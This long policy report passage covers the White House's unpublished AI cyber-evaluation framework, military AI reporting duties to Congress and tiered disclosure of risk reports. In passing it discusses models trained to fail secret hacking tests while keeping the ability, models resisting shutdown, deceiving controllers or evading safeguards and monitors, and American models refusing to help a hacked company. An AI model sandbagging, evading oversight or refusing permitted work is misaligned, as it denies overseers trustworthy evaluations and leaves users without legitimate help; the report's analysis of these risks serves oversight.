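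They asked nine sets of questions. Some were about the rules, such as what standard a model must fail before the government restricts it and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. Others were about fairness, including what notice a company gets, whether it can submit technical evidence and how it can appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

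In one question, the senators asked what legal authority supported informal demands that officials make of a company facing possible export controls, and how the administration recorded those demands. Records matter for any later inquiry because the government had given Anthropic its evidence verbally. If officials also agreed on the remedies by phone, a committee might find few documents even after a successful subpoena.

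The senators asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". This format would have required officials to separate secrets, which may well include the details of a working jailbreak, from information that was merely unpublished, such as how an appeals process works.

The answer was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the senators received one. As members of the minority party, they could not compel a reply. If one did arrive, it did not lead to the public framework they wanted.

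### The framework nobody outside can read

On the day the senators wrote, the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and observers had expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

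The next day, staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia met officials to review the framework. Sources told Axios that only companies in the process would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order did not require anyone to publish them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else.

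Pressure to publish the framework grew over the following weeks. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies on 3 September, amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that also wanted it published. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and apparently remained so in early December.

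### The case for secrecy

A benchmark of hacking ability is sensitive because it might include unfixed weaknesses in real software or techniques that the NSA uses against foreign networks. Hickok, who opposes the order's secrecy overall, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the threshold would also reveal how much hacking ability American officials think the country can withstand, and a hostile state could then aim to build a model above that level.

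Developers might also train to the test. A company that wanted to avoid a review would want a low score, unlike on most benchmarks. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them while leaving its general hacking ability intact. The government would then clear a dangerous model, and the company's customers would discover the ability later.

Participating companies may be able to work out the threshold even if officials keep it secret. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a developer submits several versions of a model, whose relative strength it knows from its own tests. Each answer of "covered" or "not covered" can halve the possible range for the threshold, so five answers would narrow it to about three points. Officials could limit repeat submissions, and real scores are rarely this tidy. Still, a company that deals with the NSA regularly will probably learn far more about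 the threshold than one that never does.

Another defence, from a column in Semafor, is that the science of AI safety testing is so immature that the government may not have much of a method to hide. On this view, the scheme's practical use is to give officials early knowledge of what is coming, which is useful for both attack and defence and which they would want to keep private anyway. The immaturity of the science seems a good reason not to present the tests as proof of safety, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the rules, because outside researchers could help improve the method.

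### The case against

The senators' main objection was that secret rules are unpredictable. A hospital or bank that builds its systems on an American model has to consider whether the government might switch it off without notice. The senators argued that some will choose a Chinese model instead, and noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, though one share price is weak evidence. They also cited a company hacked by OpenAI's models in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help. Developers were responsible for that refusal, but the senators suggested that companies may overcorrect when they cannot see the government's standards.

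Secret rules also make unequal treatment harder to detect. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and sent joint comments on it. They reportedly asked to keep comparing versions of their models during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Stan reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. That spares their developers a review but leaves a gap, because a downloadable model that can hack a bank is at least as dangerous as a closed one that can do the same.

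The choice of trusted partners creates another opportunity for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other party, or delaying one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but any administration could commit them. Under secret rules, a legislator would struggle even to find out who the trusted partners were.

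No outsider checks the quality of the tests either. If the benchmark is too easy, the NSA will designate harmless models and needlessly delay them, and if it is too narrow, dangerous models will escape designation. The White House accord that six companies signed in September does not obviously help. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but those auditors will examine the companies' safety measures, not the government's benchmark.

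### Could the government publish the procedure and hide the tests?

Both sides could be right, because they are mostly arguing about different documents. The case for secrecy is about the tests and the threshold, while the strongest complaints are about the rules around them. The government could publish the rules and keep the tests and threshold secret, much as an examination board publishes its syllabus and appeals process but keeps the questions secret until the exam. The table gives a rough judgement of what is at stake in each part of the scheme.

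| Part of the scheme | Risk in publishing it | Cost of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, deadlines and appeals | Very low | Companies can't plan, and overseers can't tell whether officials broke the rules |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Low | Favouritism is hard to detect |
| Kinds of cyber capability that count | Moderate, because adversaries learn what worries the government | Developers can't tell when to ask for a ruling |
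| Exact threshold | High | Borderline models need a ruling every time |
| Test tasks and answers | Very high | Outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests |
| Yearly number of models tested and designated | Low | Congress can't tell whether companies take part |

The difficult row is the kinds of capability that count. A public description might read "can break into a defended corporate network without human help". A developer could respond by training its model to be worse at this, which the government should want as long as the ability really disappears. But the model might instead learn to fail only the tasks in the test. Keeping the tasks secret and changing them regularly guards against this, even when the description is public. Britain's AI Security Institute already works in a similar way.

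Publishing the procedure would give officials less freedom to improvise in an emergency and might commit them to rules that soon become outdated. They could reduce both problems by dating each version and including an emergency exception whose use they must later explain. Publication would invite few lawsuits under the order, because it states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

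It would only partly answer the complaint about unpredictability. A developer would know whom to ask, how long a ruling takes and what recourse it had, but still couldn't be sure of the result. The order already allows an early private ruling, which would help companies that take part, though their customers would have to trust them.

In the Fable case, a published framework under the June order would not have bound the Commerce Department on 12 June, because the department used export controls. To prevent a repeat, the published procedure would have to cover every power the government might use to restrict a model, as the senators requested. It could then require officials to give the company written evidence, in a secure setting if necessary, and a deadline for responding.

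A public procedure would make unequal treatment easier to suspect but no easier to prove. If the NSA designated one company's model and cleared a rival's with similar published abilities, the reason might be a secret test result or favouritism. Only someone who could see both sets of results could tell, so the procedure would still need a reviewer with a security clearance, access to the scores and no stake in the decision. The order does not provide for such a reviewer, although Congress could give the job to the Government Accountability Office or one of its own committees.

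## How does reporting differ for military and intelligence AI?

The US military and intelligence agencies usually assess their own AI systems and answer to committees of Congress, with no outside regulator. Recent defence acts require several reports, mostly on autonomous weapons and on the Defense Department's progress in building an assessment process. As of December 2026, none of these requirements obliges the department to send Congress its risk assessment of a particular system before using that system. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), would require notice before the first use of each type of high-risk application.

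### Why the state assesses a use

A developer assesses a model that millions of people may use for purposes the developer can't foresee. A military usually knows the purpose, so it can assess one use in one mission. If a supply depot uses a language model to order spare parts and the model misreads a document, a truck stays in the garage for another week. If an air force unit uses the same model to recommend targets, the same mistake could send a missile into a hospital. The capability evaluation would be identical in both cases, but an assessment of the targeting use has to cover what the developer never sees, such as the rules of engagement, how long an officer has to check each recommendation, and what happens if the enemy feeds the system false data.

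The risks also differ. Laws on commercial models mostly address catastrophes, such as a terrorist getting expert help with a biological weapon. A military worries about unlawful force, meaning an attack that breaks the laws of war, and about mission failure, as when jamming makes a drone lose its target. A strike that wrongly killed a family of six could be a war crime, yet it would fall far below California's threshold of more than 50 people. Intelligence agencies also risk spying unlawfully on their own country's citizens.

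The EU AI Act excludes military systems, and American states can't regulate the Pentagon's operations, so oversight falls to the legislature. Congress can refuse to pay for a system or ban it by law, but it can't fine an agency.

An agency may also know too little about its own systems to give Congress a useful answer. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but if nobody monitors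 a deployed system, the agency will have no monitoring results to give a committee. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Agencies also withhold some unclassified documents. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, and the new version describes potential systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine is not classified, but the newest edition available to the public dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but outsiders can't easily check that assurance against the doctrine.

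### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, three days after he ordered the classified cyber benchmark for commercial models, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which the Biden administration had issued in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). NSPM-11 is a presidential instruction, not a statute, so a later president could replace it just as easily.

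The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt has four qualities:

- Reliability: it performs as required under given conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps performing outside the conditions it was meant for.
- Steerability: people can shape its behaviour towards a set of objectives.
- Controllability: people can monitor it and correct it.

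Agencies must test their systems, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. The memorandum also calls for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements, and for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues".

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the change in testing in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of commentaries with the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz. Biden's framework routed voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST, a civilian agency. Under NSPM-11, the national security agencies build their own testing. An advantage is that their testers know the missions and hold the clearances, but the people who buy, test and use a system may all report to the same secretary.

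Under the memorandum's rule on contracts, agencies report exceptions to the White House. The rule requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no company may be able to switch off a system the military depends on. It followed a dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, for example to keep testing a company's model, but must report it in writing within 30 days to two presidential assistants, one for national security and one for science and technology.

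The text requires no reports to Congress, on these exceptions or anything else. A committee could ask for the exception reports, but White House advisers seldom testify, so the committee would probably do better to ask the agency that granted the exception. The governance policy could add a report to Congress, and duties Congress has already imposed by statute still apply.

Horowitz finds more continuity with the Biden memorandum than the White House's rhetoric suggests. He thinks making commanders responsible for AI is the right approach, and one that experts in both parties have long favoured. He doubts whether this White House will respect the institutions that are supposed to check it, which is one reason he wants Congress to keep watching. Nguyen goes further and wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

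### Which of its documents have appeared

NSPM-11 gave agencies 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce the classified annex, the governance policy, a plan for computing resources and a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It set a 120-day deadline, 3 October, for other documents, including a joint strategy for managing AI risk and standard methods for testing national security AI.

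The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the directive's definitions. The department could have issued a new version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

It is unclear whether the agencies finished the rest. The memorandum mentions publication only for the risk strategy and, "where appropriate", the testing methods, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency missed a deadline or finished a document and kept it private. The annex would probably stay secret in either case.

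The Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported follow-up guidance on 2 December. If the president establishes the command, he must notify Congress within 60 days. Legislators would learn from that notice that the command exists, but not how safe its weapons are.

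### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot; someone might, for example, deploy a weapon in a particular area and let it choose its own targets there.

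*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes the approval process. Three senior officials normally approve a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three approves it again before deployment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive, since it is the department's own policy.

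That possibility worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The concern is reasonable because a weaker directive would also weaken compliance reporting. If the new version no longer required a review, the department could skip it without having a waiver to report.

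### What Congress has a right to know

Congress sets most military reporting duties in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Reports usually go to the "congressional defense committees", meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The table lists the main duties, all of which are law. It draws on Basumallik and colleagues and on the statutory text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

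| Provision | What the Pentagon must report | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 act | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Defence committees | Within 30 days of the change |
| FY2025 act | Lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed, including those with waivers | Defence committees | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| FY2026 act, section 1061 | Each waiver of the directive, with its rationale and expected duration | Defence committees | Within 30 days of the waiver |
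| FY2026 act, section 1533 | Progress on a standard way of assessing AI models | Defence committees | Within 30 days of completing each of four steps |
| FY2026 act, section 1535 | Policy, forecasts and risks for advanced AI | Congress | By 31 January 2027 |

If the Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09, it must brief the committees within a month, even if it doesn't publish the new text. Section 1061 requires the department to make each waiver notice unclassified, though it can attach a classified annex. This is stricter than the contract rule in NSPM-11, under which an exception goes only to the White House. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department does not have to tell the committees when a waiver lasts longer than the department predicted.

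Section 1533 comes closest to a system of risk assessment. It requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to develop standards for performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The section set a deadline of 1 June 2026 to create the team, with the assessment framework due a year later. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

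The duty to brief Congress is weaker than these dates suggest. The 30 days start when the department completes each step, so a missed deadline doesn't trigger a briefing. The briefing covers the department's progress in carrying out the section, so an official could truthfully report in January 2028 that the department had assessed every major system, without revealing what it found.

The definition of a major system excludes more systems. A system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and cannot be used only for research or testing. A chatbot for drafting emails could qualify if a breach would cause serious harm, while a targeting tool with 40 expert users would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such exclusions may cover the most powerful systems, because those could have few users. They suggest that Congress ask how the department plans to assess these systems.

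Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities or better. The committee's report is due at the end of January 2027. The act required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but three months later no public material showed that it had. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before it reports. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a staff briefing on the committee.

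The main provision for intelligence agencies is section 6603, which ETO AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. It requires testing standards "in proportion to risk" for models that agencies use, covering performance, safety and lawfulness in tasks such as translation. Agencies must apply their AI policies as far as possible to publicly available models that they run on classified networks. The section sets no deadline and does not require a report to Congress.

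An agency could therefore test a commercial model on intercepted phone calls, find that it often mistranslates threats in one dialect, and record the result without telling anyone outside the agency. The intelligence committees would learn of it only if they asked or if the agency considered it significant enough to report.

### What the next defence act might add

Congress had apparently not finished the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 by early December 2026, so none of its AI provisions were settled law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate has a separate bill, S. 4784. In mid-November the two houses still had to negotiate a common text. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defence spending, according to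 Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

The drafts differ most on autonomous weapons. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the humans responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version prescribes the policy in much more detail, though Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address the existing waivers. If Congress dropped waivers without saying so clearly, the Pentagon and the committees could disagree over whether section 1061 still applied. Both drafts also cover the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon.

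The midterm elections add to the uncertainty. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Their senior members will then chair committees and be able to seek subpoenas, when before they could only send letters. That may give legislators more information about military AI in 2027 than any clause in the unfinished bill would.

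### How S. 4656 would work

Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656 on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. It is worth studying even if it lapses, because it specifies who would report what, to whom and when.

The bill applies to "high-consequence" applications of AI by the Defense Department, including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems. Before the department could deploy one, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to determine in writing that the department had met the bill's requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review, a record of known limitations, procedures for switching the system off, and a plan for monitoring it.

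The Secretary of Defense would then notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first deployment. If the Army wanted to begin using AI on 20 June to recommend targets, the notice would be due by 5 June. It would describe the application and its mission, summarise the tests, explain the safeguards and fallback procedures, and identify the people accountable. In "extraordinary circumstances" the Secretary could instead notify the committees up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation.

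Two weeks for committee questions seems a reasonable delay for a system that helps choose whom to kill, though Hegseth's department might object that this is too slow. His AI strategy of January 2026 held that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". But the 48-hour exception covers emergencies, and the committees would have no veto over most deployments.

A bigger weakness is that the duty applies to the first deployment of a *category* of application. Once the Army had given notice of "target recommendation", it could argue that a second tool in the same category needed no notice, even if it had tested that tool less thoroughly. The Secretary would run the process that defines the categories and would have a reason to keep them broad. The committees would also get a summary of the tests rather than the results.

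The bill is far stricter on autonomous weapons. It would ban most of them, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. Thirty days before fielding an exempt weapon, the Secretary would have to certify to the congressional defense committees that it met the bill's conditions. To field any other autonomous weapon, the department would have to submit a request with a classified annex, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission.

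The annex would protect the technical details, but the resolution would be a public law, so an adversary could learn from it that the weapon existed and what it was for. Supporters might reply that Congress should not approve autonomous killing in secret. That is fair in principle, but the department might abandon a few useful weapons rather than reveal them.

### A commercial model sold to the military

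Much of the military's AI comes from companies that also sell to the public, so the developer assesses the model and the department assesses its military use. Under current law, no single overseer has a right to see both assessments.

S. 4656 would require every contract with a developer of a frontier model, as designated by the Secretary, to include a clause on reporting incidents. The developer would have 72 hours to report events such as the theft of a model's weights, an infiltration attempt by a foreign adversary or tampering with training data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior" that it had not already disclosed. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, with the same deadline for incidents the department discovered itself.

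If a developer discovered on 1 March that someone had stolen a model's weights, the department would hear by 4 March and the committees by 11 March. If it discovered instead that the model had been evading its safeguards, the department would hear by 8 March and the committees by 15 March. California requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so Congress would learn of some thefts that the state would not.

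The bill's definition of concerning behaviour is broad enough to include results from ordinary tests. It covers a materially increased capability for cyberattack, and AI research that leads towards more powerful systems. A developer whose latest model became much better at hacking could have to report this to the department even if nothing had gone wrong. The clause would also apply to any model the contractor had developed, apparently including those it had never sold to the military. Congressional committees could therefore learn about risks from internal use, reports of which go confidentially to a state office under California's law.

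The bill starts the Secretary's seven-day period with a contractor's report "under subsection (b)", but subsection (b) covers guidance, and the reporting duty is in subsection (c). A court would probably understand what Congress meant, and the sponsors could easily correct the error. More seriously, the bill would not require the department to tell the developer about a flaw the department found itself, which leaves the same gap as the EU's military exclusion.

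NSPM-11 could make repairs harder too. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that wanted to fix a dangerous flaw in every copy of a system would need permission to change the military's copy. The rule protects operations from sudden changes, and the developer's request would alert the agency to the flaw, but the rule doesn't require the agency to tell Congress.

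Committees can also ask the developer directly. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. A company that depends on government contracts may hesitate to give a committee more than the White House wants, at least without a subpoena.

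### A public summary

Unlike S. 4656, Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) provides for a public version of its reports. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed adding the amendment to the House defence bill in June. It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

The amendment would require the Pentagon to review the catastrophic and other significant risks of its advanced AI, including unlawful surveillance, weapons that lack proper human control, and systems that resist shutdown. It would cover models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of California's threshold. The department would have 180 days to report to Congress, and an unclassified summary would follow within 30 days of the report.

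The wording leaves some doubt about how firm the duty to publish a summary would be. The duty appears among the subjects the review must address, as part of guidelines for public transparency, not as a separate order to the Secretary. Officials could argue that they only had to write guidelines containing the requirement. If Foushee wanted to guarantee a summary, a separate sentence directing the Secretary to publish one would be safer.

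Congress could adopt both her design and Gillibrand's, since they would serve different purposes. A notice about one targeting tool is useful to a committee because it is specific, but that detail would make it hard to publish without revealing a mission. A review of the whole department would be less useful for judging any one system, but the public could learn from it which dangers the Pentagon takes seriously without the review revealing an operation.

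The amendment would also ban spending on any advanced system that demonstrates the ability to resist shutdown or materially deceive the people controlling it, even if the attempt fails. This could discourage honest testing, because an official who wants to keep a model would have good reason not to run a test that might get it banned. The amendment partly addresses this by requiring standards for testing, but those standards belong to a separate process for banning systems that the Secretary finds too risky.

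### Commercial and state reporting compared

The commercial column below is based on California's SB 53 and the EU rules, including the voluntary Code of Practice. The last column shows what S. 4656 would do if Congress passed it.

| | Commercial models, California and EU | Military and intelligence AI, current US law | S. 4656 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The developer | The agency that uses the system | The Defense Department, with a senior official's written approval |
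| Subject | A model and the harm it could cause | Mainly autonomous weapons, waivers and progress on assessment | Categories of high-consequence use, plus incidents |
| Recipient | A state office or the EU's AI Office | Congressional defence committees; intelligence committees for significant intelligence activities | Armed services committees; defence committees for weapon certifications |
| Timing | At release; every three months for internal use in California; 2 to 15 days for most incidents | Yearly for autonomous weapons; 30 days for waivers and policy changes | 15 days before first deployment, or 48 hours after in an emergency; 7 days for incidents |
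| Ground for secrecy | Mainly trade secrets, security and public safety | Mainly classification | Classification, trade secrets and security |
| Public version | A transparency report in California; a summary in the EU where necessary | No general requirement | None |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover in the EU | No fine; Congress can cut funding or change the law | No penalty clause; a contractor could face action for breach of contract |

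## How can one assessment be written for readers with different access?

A developer may have to report findings about one model to a state office, the EU's AI Office, a committee of Congress and the public. It can write one full assessment and derive the other versions from it, removing or generalising whatever each reader is not allowed to see. This approach, called tiered disclosure, works only if every version leads its reader to the same conclusion about the risk. The laws described so far mostly leave it to the developer to ensure this.

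Governments have attached classified annexes to unclassified reports for decades. Two proposals for frontier AI similarly imply that different readers need different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) argued that developers should report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would receive evidence of capabilities useful for both defence and harm, then pass it to the agencies and companies best placed to respond.

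### Writing the full version first

The author first writes the whole assessment as if every reader had full access. An author who begins with the public version and adds detail later may never write down the awkward findings.

Next, the author marks each passage with the reason for restricting it: classified, commercially confidential or hazardous. US officials already mark classified documents paragraph by paragraph, but mainly to show how secret each passage is. An AI assessment should also give the reason, because each reason rules out different readers. A passage with two marks should go only to readers who are allowed to see both kinds of material.

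The author then produces the other versions by removing marked passages or generalising them. "The model exploited a flaw in the login page of a named product" might become "the model exploited a previously unknown flaw in widely used software". Generalising is usually better, since the reader still learns what happened. Removal suits material the reader has no use for, such as working attack code. A short note should mark each change and give the kind of material and the reason, for example "two paragraphs on how the filter detects requests, removed as hazardous".

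The last step is to check that the versions agree. The developer can give each version to a different colleague who hasn't seen the others, and ask how high the risk is and how sure the assessors are. If the person with the public summary answers "low" and the person with the technical annex answers "moderate", the summary has left out something important. If a classified finding changes the conclusion, the unclassified text can't keep the old one. If the new conclusion is itself classified, the public summary should give none, because a visible omission does less damage than false reassurance.

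### Four tiers and what a legislator needs from them

Most schemes use some of the tiers below. Access to one tier does not guarantee access to another, so a reader of the classified annex may have no access to the technical one.

| Tier | Usual readers | Contents | What a legislator without technical staff needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | The conclusion, main evidence and a list of what is missing | Whether the risk is rising, and how sure the assessors are |
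| Confidential regulator report | The regulator, and sometimes a committee | Safeguards, failures, disagreements and planned repairs | What went wrong, who must fix it and by when |
| Technical annex | Evaluators, auditors and the regulator's specialists | Test methods, settings, scoring rules and full results | A page on what the tests can't show, and the name of an independent expert who checked them |
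| Classified annex | Cleared readers with a need to know | Government test results and intelligence | Whether it changes the unclassified conclusion |

A legislator with no scientific adviser gains little from 80 pages of test logs, so each restricted document should open with a plain-language page that links the evidence to a decision, such as whether the regulator needs a new power. That page should carry its own markings so that, if it contains nothing secret, the legislator can take it out of the secure room and discuss it with staff.

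### Two proposals for reports on internal use

SB 53 and the EU Code let companies decide most of what a report on internal use contains. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single format that would satisfy the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The format has no legal force and goes beyond the legal minimum in several ways.

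The format covers two dangers. A model might do something harmful on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or tamper with it. For each danger, the developer has to address means, motive and opportunity. For example, a model that could write hidden weaknesses into code has the means. Tests that give it a chance to do so when no one appears to be watching might provide evidence about motive, and the share of its code that enters production without human review might provide evidence about opportunity.

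Delaney and colleagues consider reporting on a model's own misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary, with redactions to protect intellectual property or public safety. Reporting on insiders would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex. The annex would cover how the company vets staff, how many people can reach the model's weights, how many can use versions without safety filters, and how the company monitors them all. A dishonest employee could use that information to avoid detection, and companies rarely publish the results of break-in tests for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues also ask report writers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

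A technical annex would contain the prompts, scoring rules and supporting software for every evaluation, so that other developers could repeat the tests and auditors could check them. A developer that left out a recommended kind of evidence would have to explain why. Delaney and colleagues point out that readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They cite the GPT-5 evaluation in which METR skipped some sabotage tests and explained that the model's limited ability to act independently made them unnecessary. The report should also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

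The amount of work depends on how much the risk has changed. A system comes into scope if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, perhaps because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change undermines the previous argument for safety, the developer sends an update within 14 days. Otherwise it reports every three months, to catch small changes that add up to a large one. If little has happened, the quarterly report can largely repeat the last one. Expensive studies, such as trials of whether a model helps people make weapons, need not be repeated while their results remain valid.

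Charnock and colleagues instead sort the information by subject into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each subject, they weigh the value of disclosure against the harm it could do. The table summarizes their main recommendations.

| Subject | Public version | Regulator or trusted outside reviewer | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| How internal models relate to public ones | After a short delay | At once | Early news reveals research strategy |
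| Computing power used by internal models | Relative or high-level figures | Detailed figures, under a nondisclosure agreement if necessary | Rivals could respond by speeding up their own work |
| Use inside the company | Broad kinds of task | Exact place in the training process, and degree of autonomy | The details reveal proprietary methods |
| Safeguards | General description | Specific monitors and filters, and weaknesses found in testing | Attackers or misaligned models could evade them |
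| Governance | Summary of rules and procedures | Which employees have access, and audit details | Some details are sensitive or embarrassing |

Safety measures include training that shapes how a model behaves, as well as filters and monitors that catch violations. A company can usually describe the training in public without revealing a specific weakness, but describing the monitors may help someone get past them.

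For a company that can't do everything at once, one paper recommends four disclosures that offer a lot of benefit for little burden. These are the worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards it uses internally, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last figure would suit legislators well, because they wouldn't need a technical adviser to see why a fall from 90% to 30% in a year mattered.

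The proposals differ on whether to publish the number of employees who can use internal models. Charnock and colleagues would disclose an approximate number and restrict only the details, while Delaney and colleagues put the counts in the confidential annex. A rounded figure such as "about 300" seems harmless enough to publish, since it doesn't reveal who those people are or how the company monitors them.

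Sorting by danger or by subject can also put a passage in the wrong tier. The same system may monitor both models and staff, so a public paragraph about catching a misbehaving model could help a dishonest engineer avoid detection. The author therefore still has to mark individual passages. A bigger weakness of the second proposal is that, for now, companies decide what to make public, although they have the most to lose from an unflattering fact.

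### How Anthropic divides its Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, provides for several versions of each Risk Report. The public gets a redacted version. All staff with the company's regular internal clearance get one with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees get the complete text. When the company commissions an external review, it may redact the reviewer's copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because a passage is sensitive or might leak.

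The policy does not promise a copy to any regulator or legislator. Anthropic handles its legal reporting duties in separate documents.

Anthropic's grounds for redaction have widened over the past year. In the 2025 pilot, the company removed text only if it would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same test. The July policy adds privacy and legal compliance as grounds, and its commercial ground no longer mentions public benefit. Legal compliance includes contracts with third parties, so the company can create a reason to redact by signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic aims to justify each redaction briefly but warns that many justifications will be very general.

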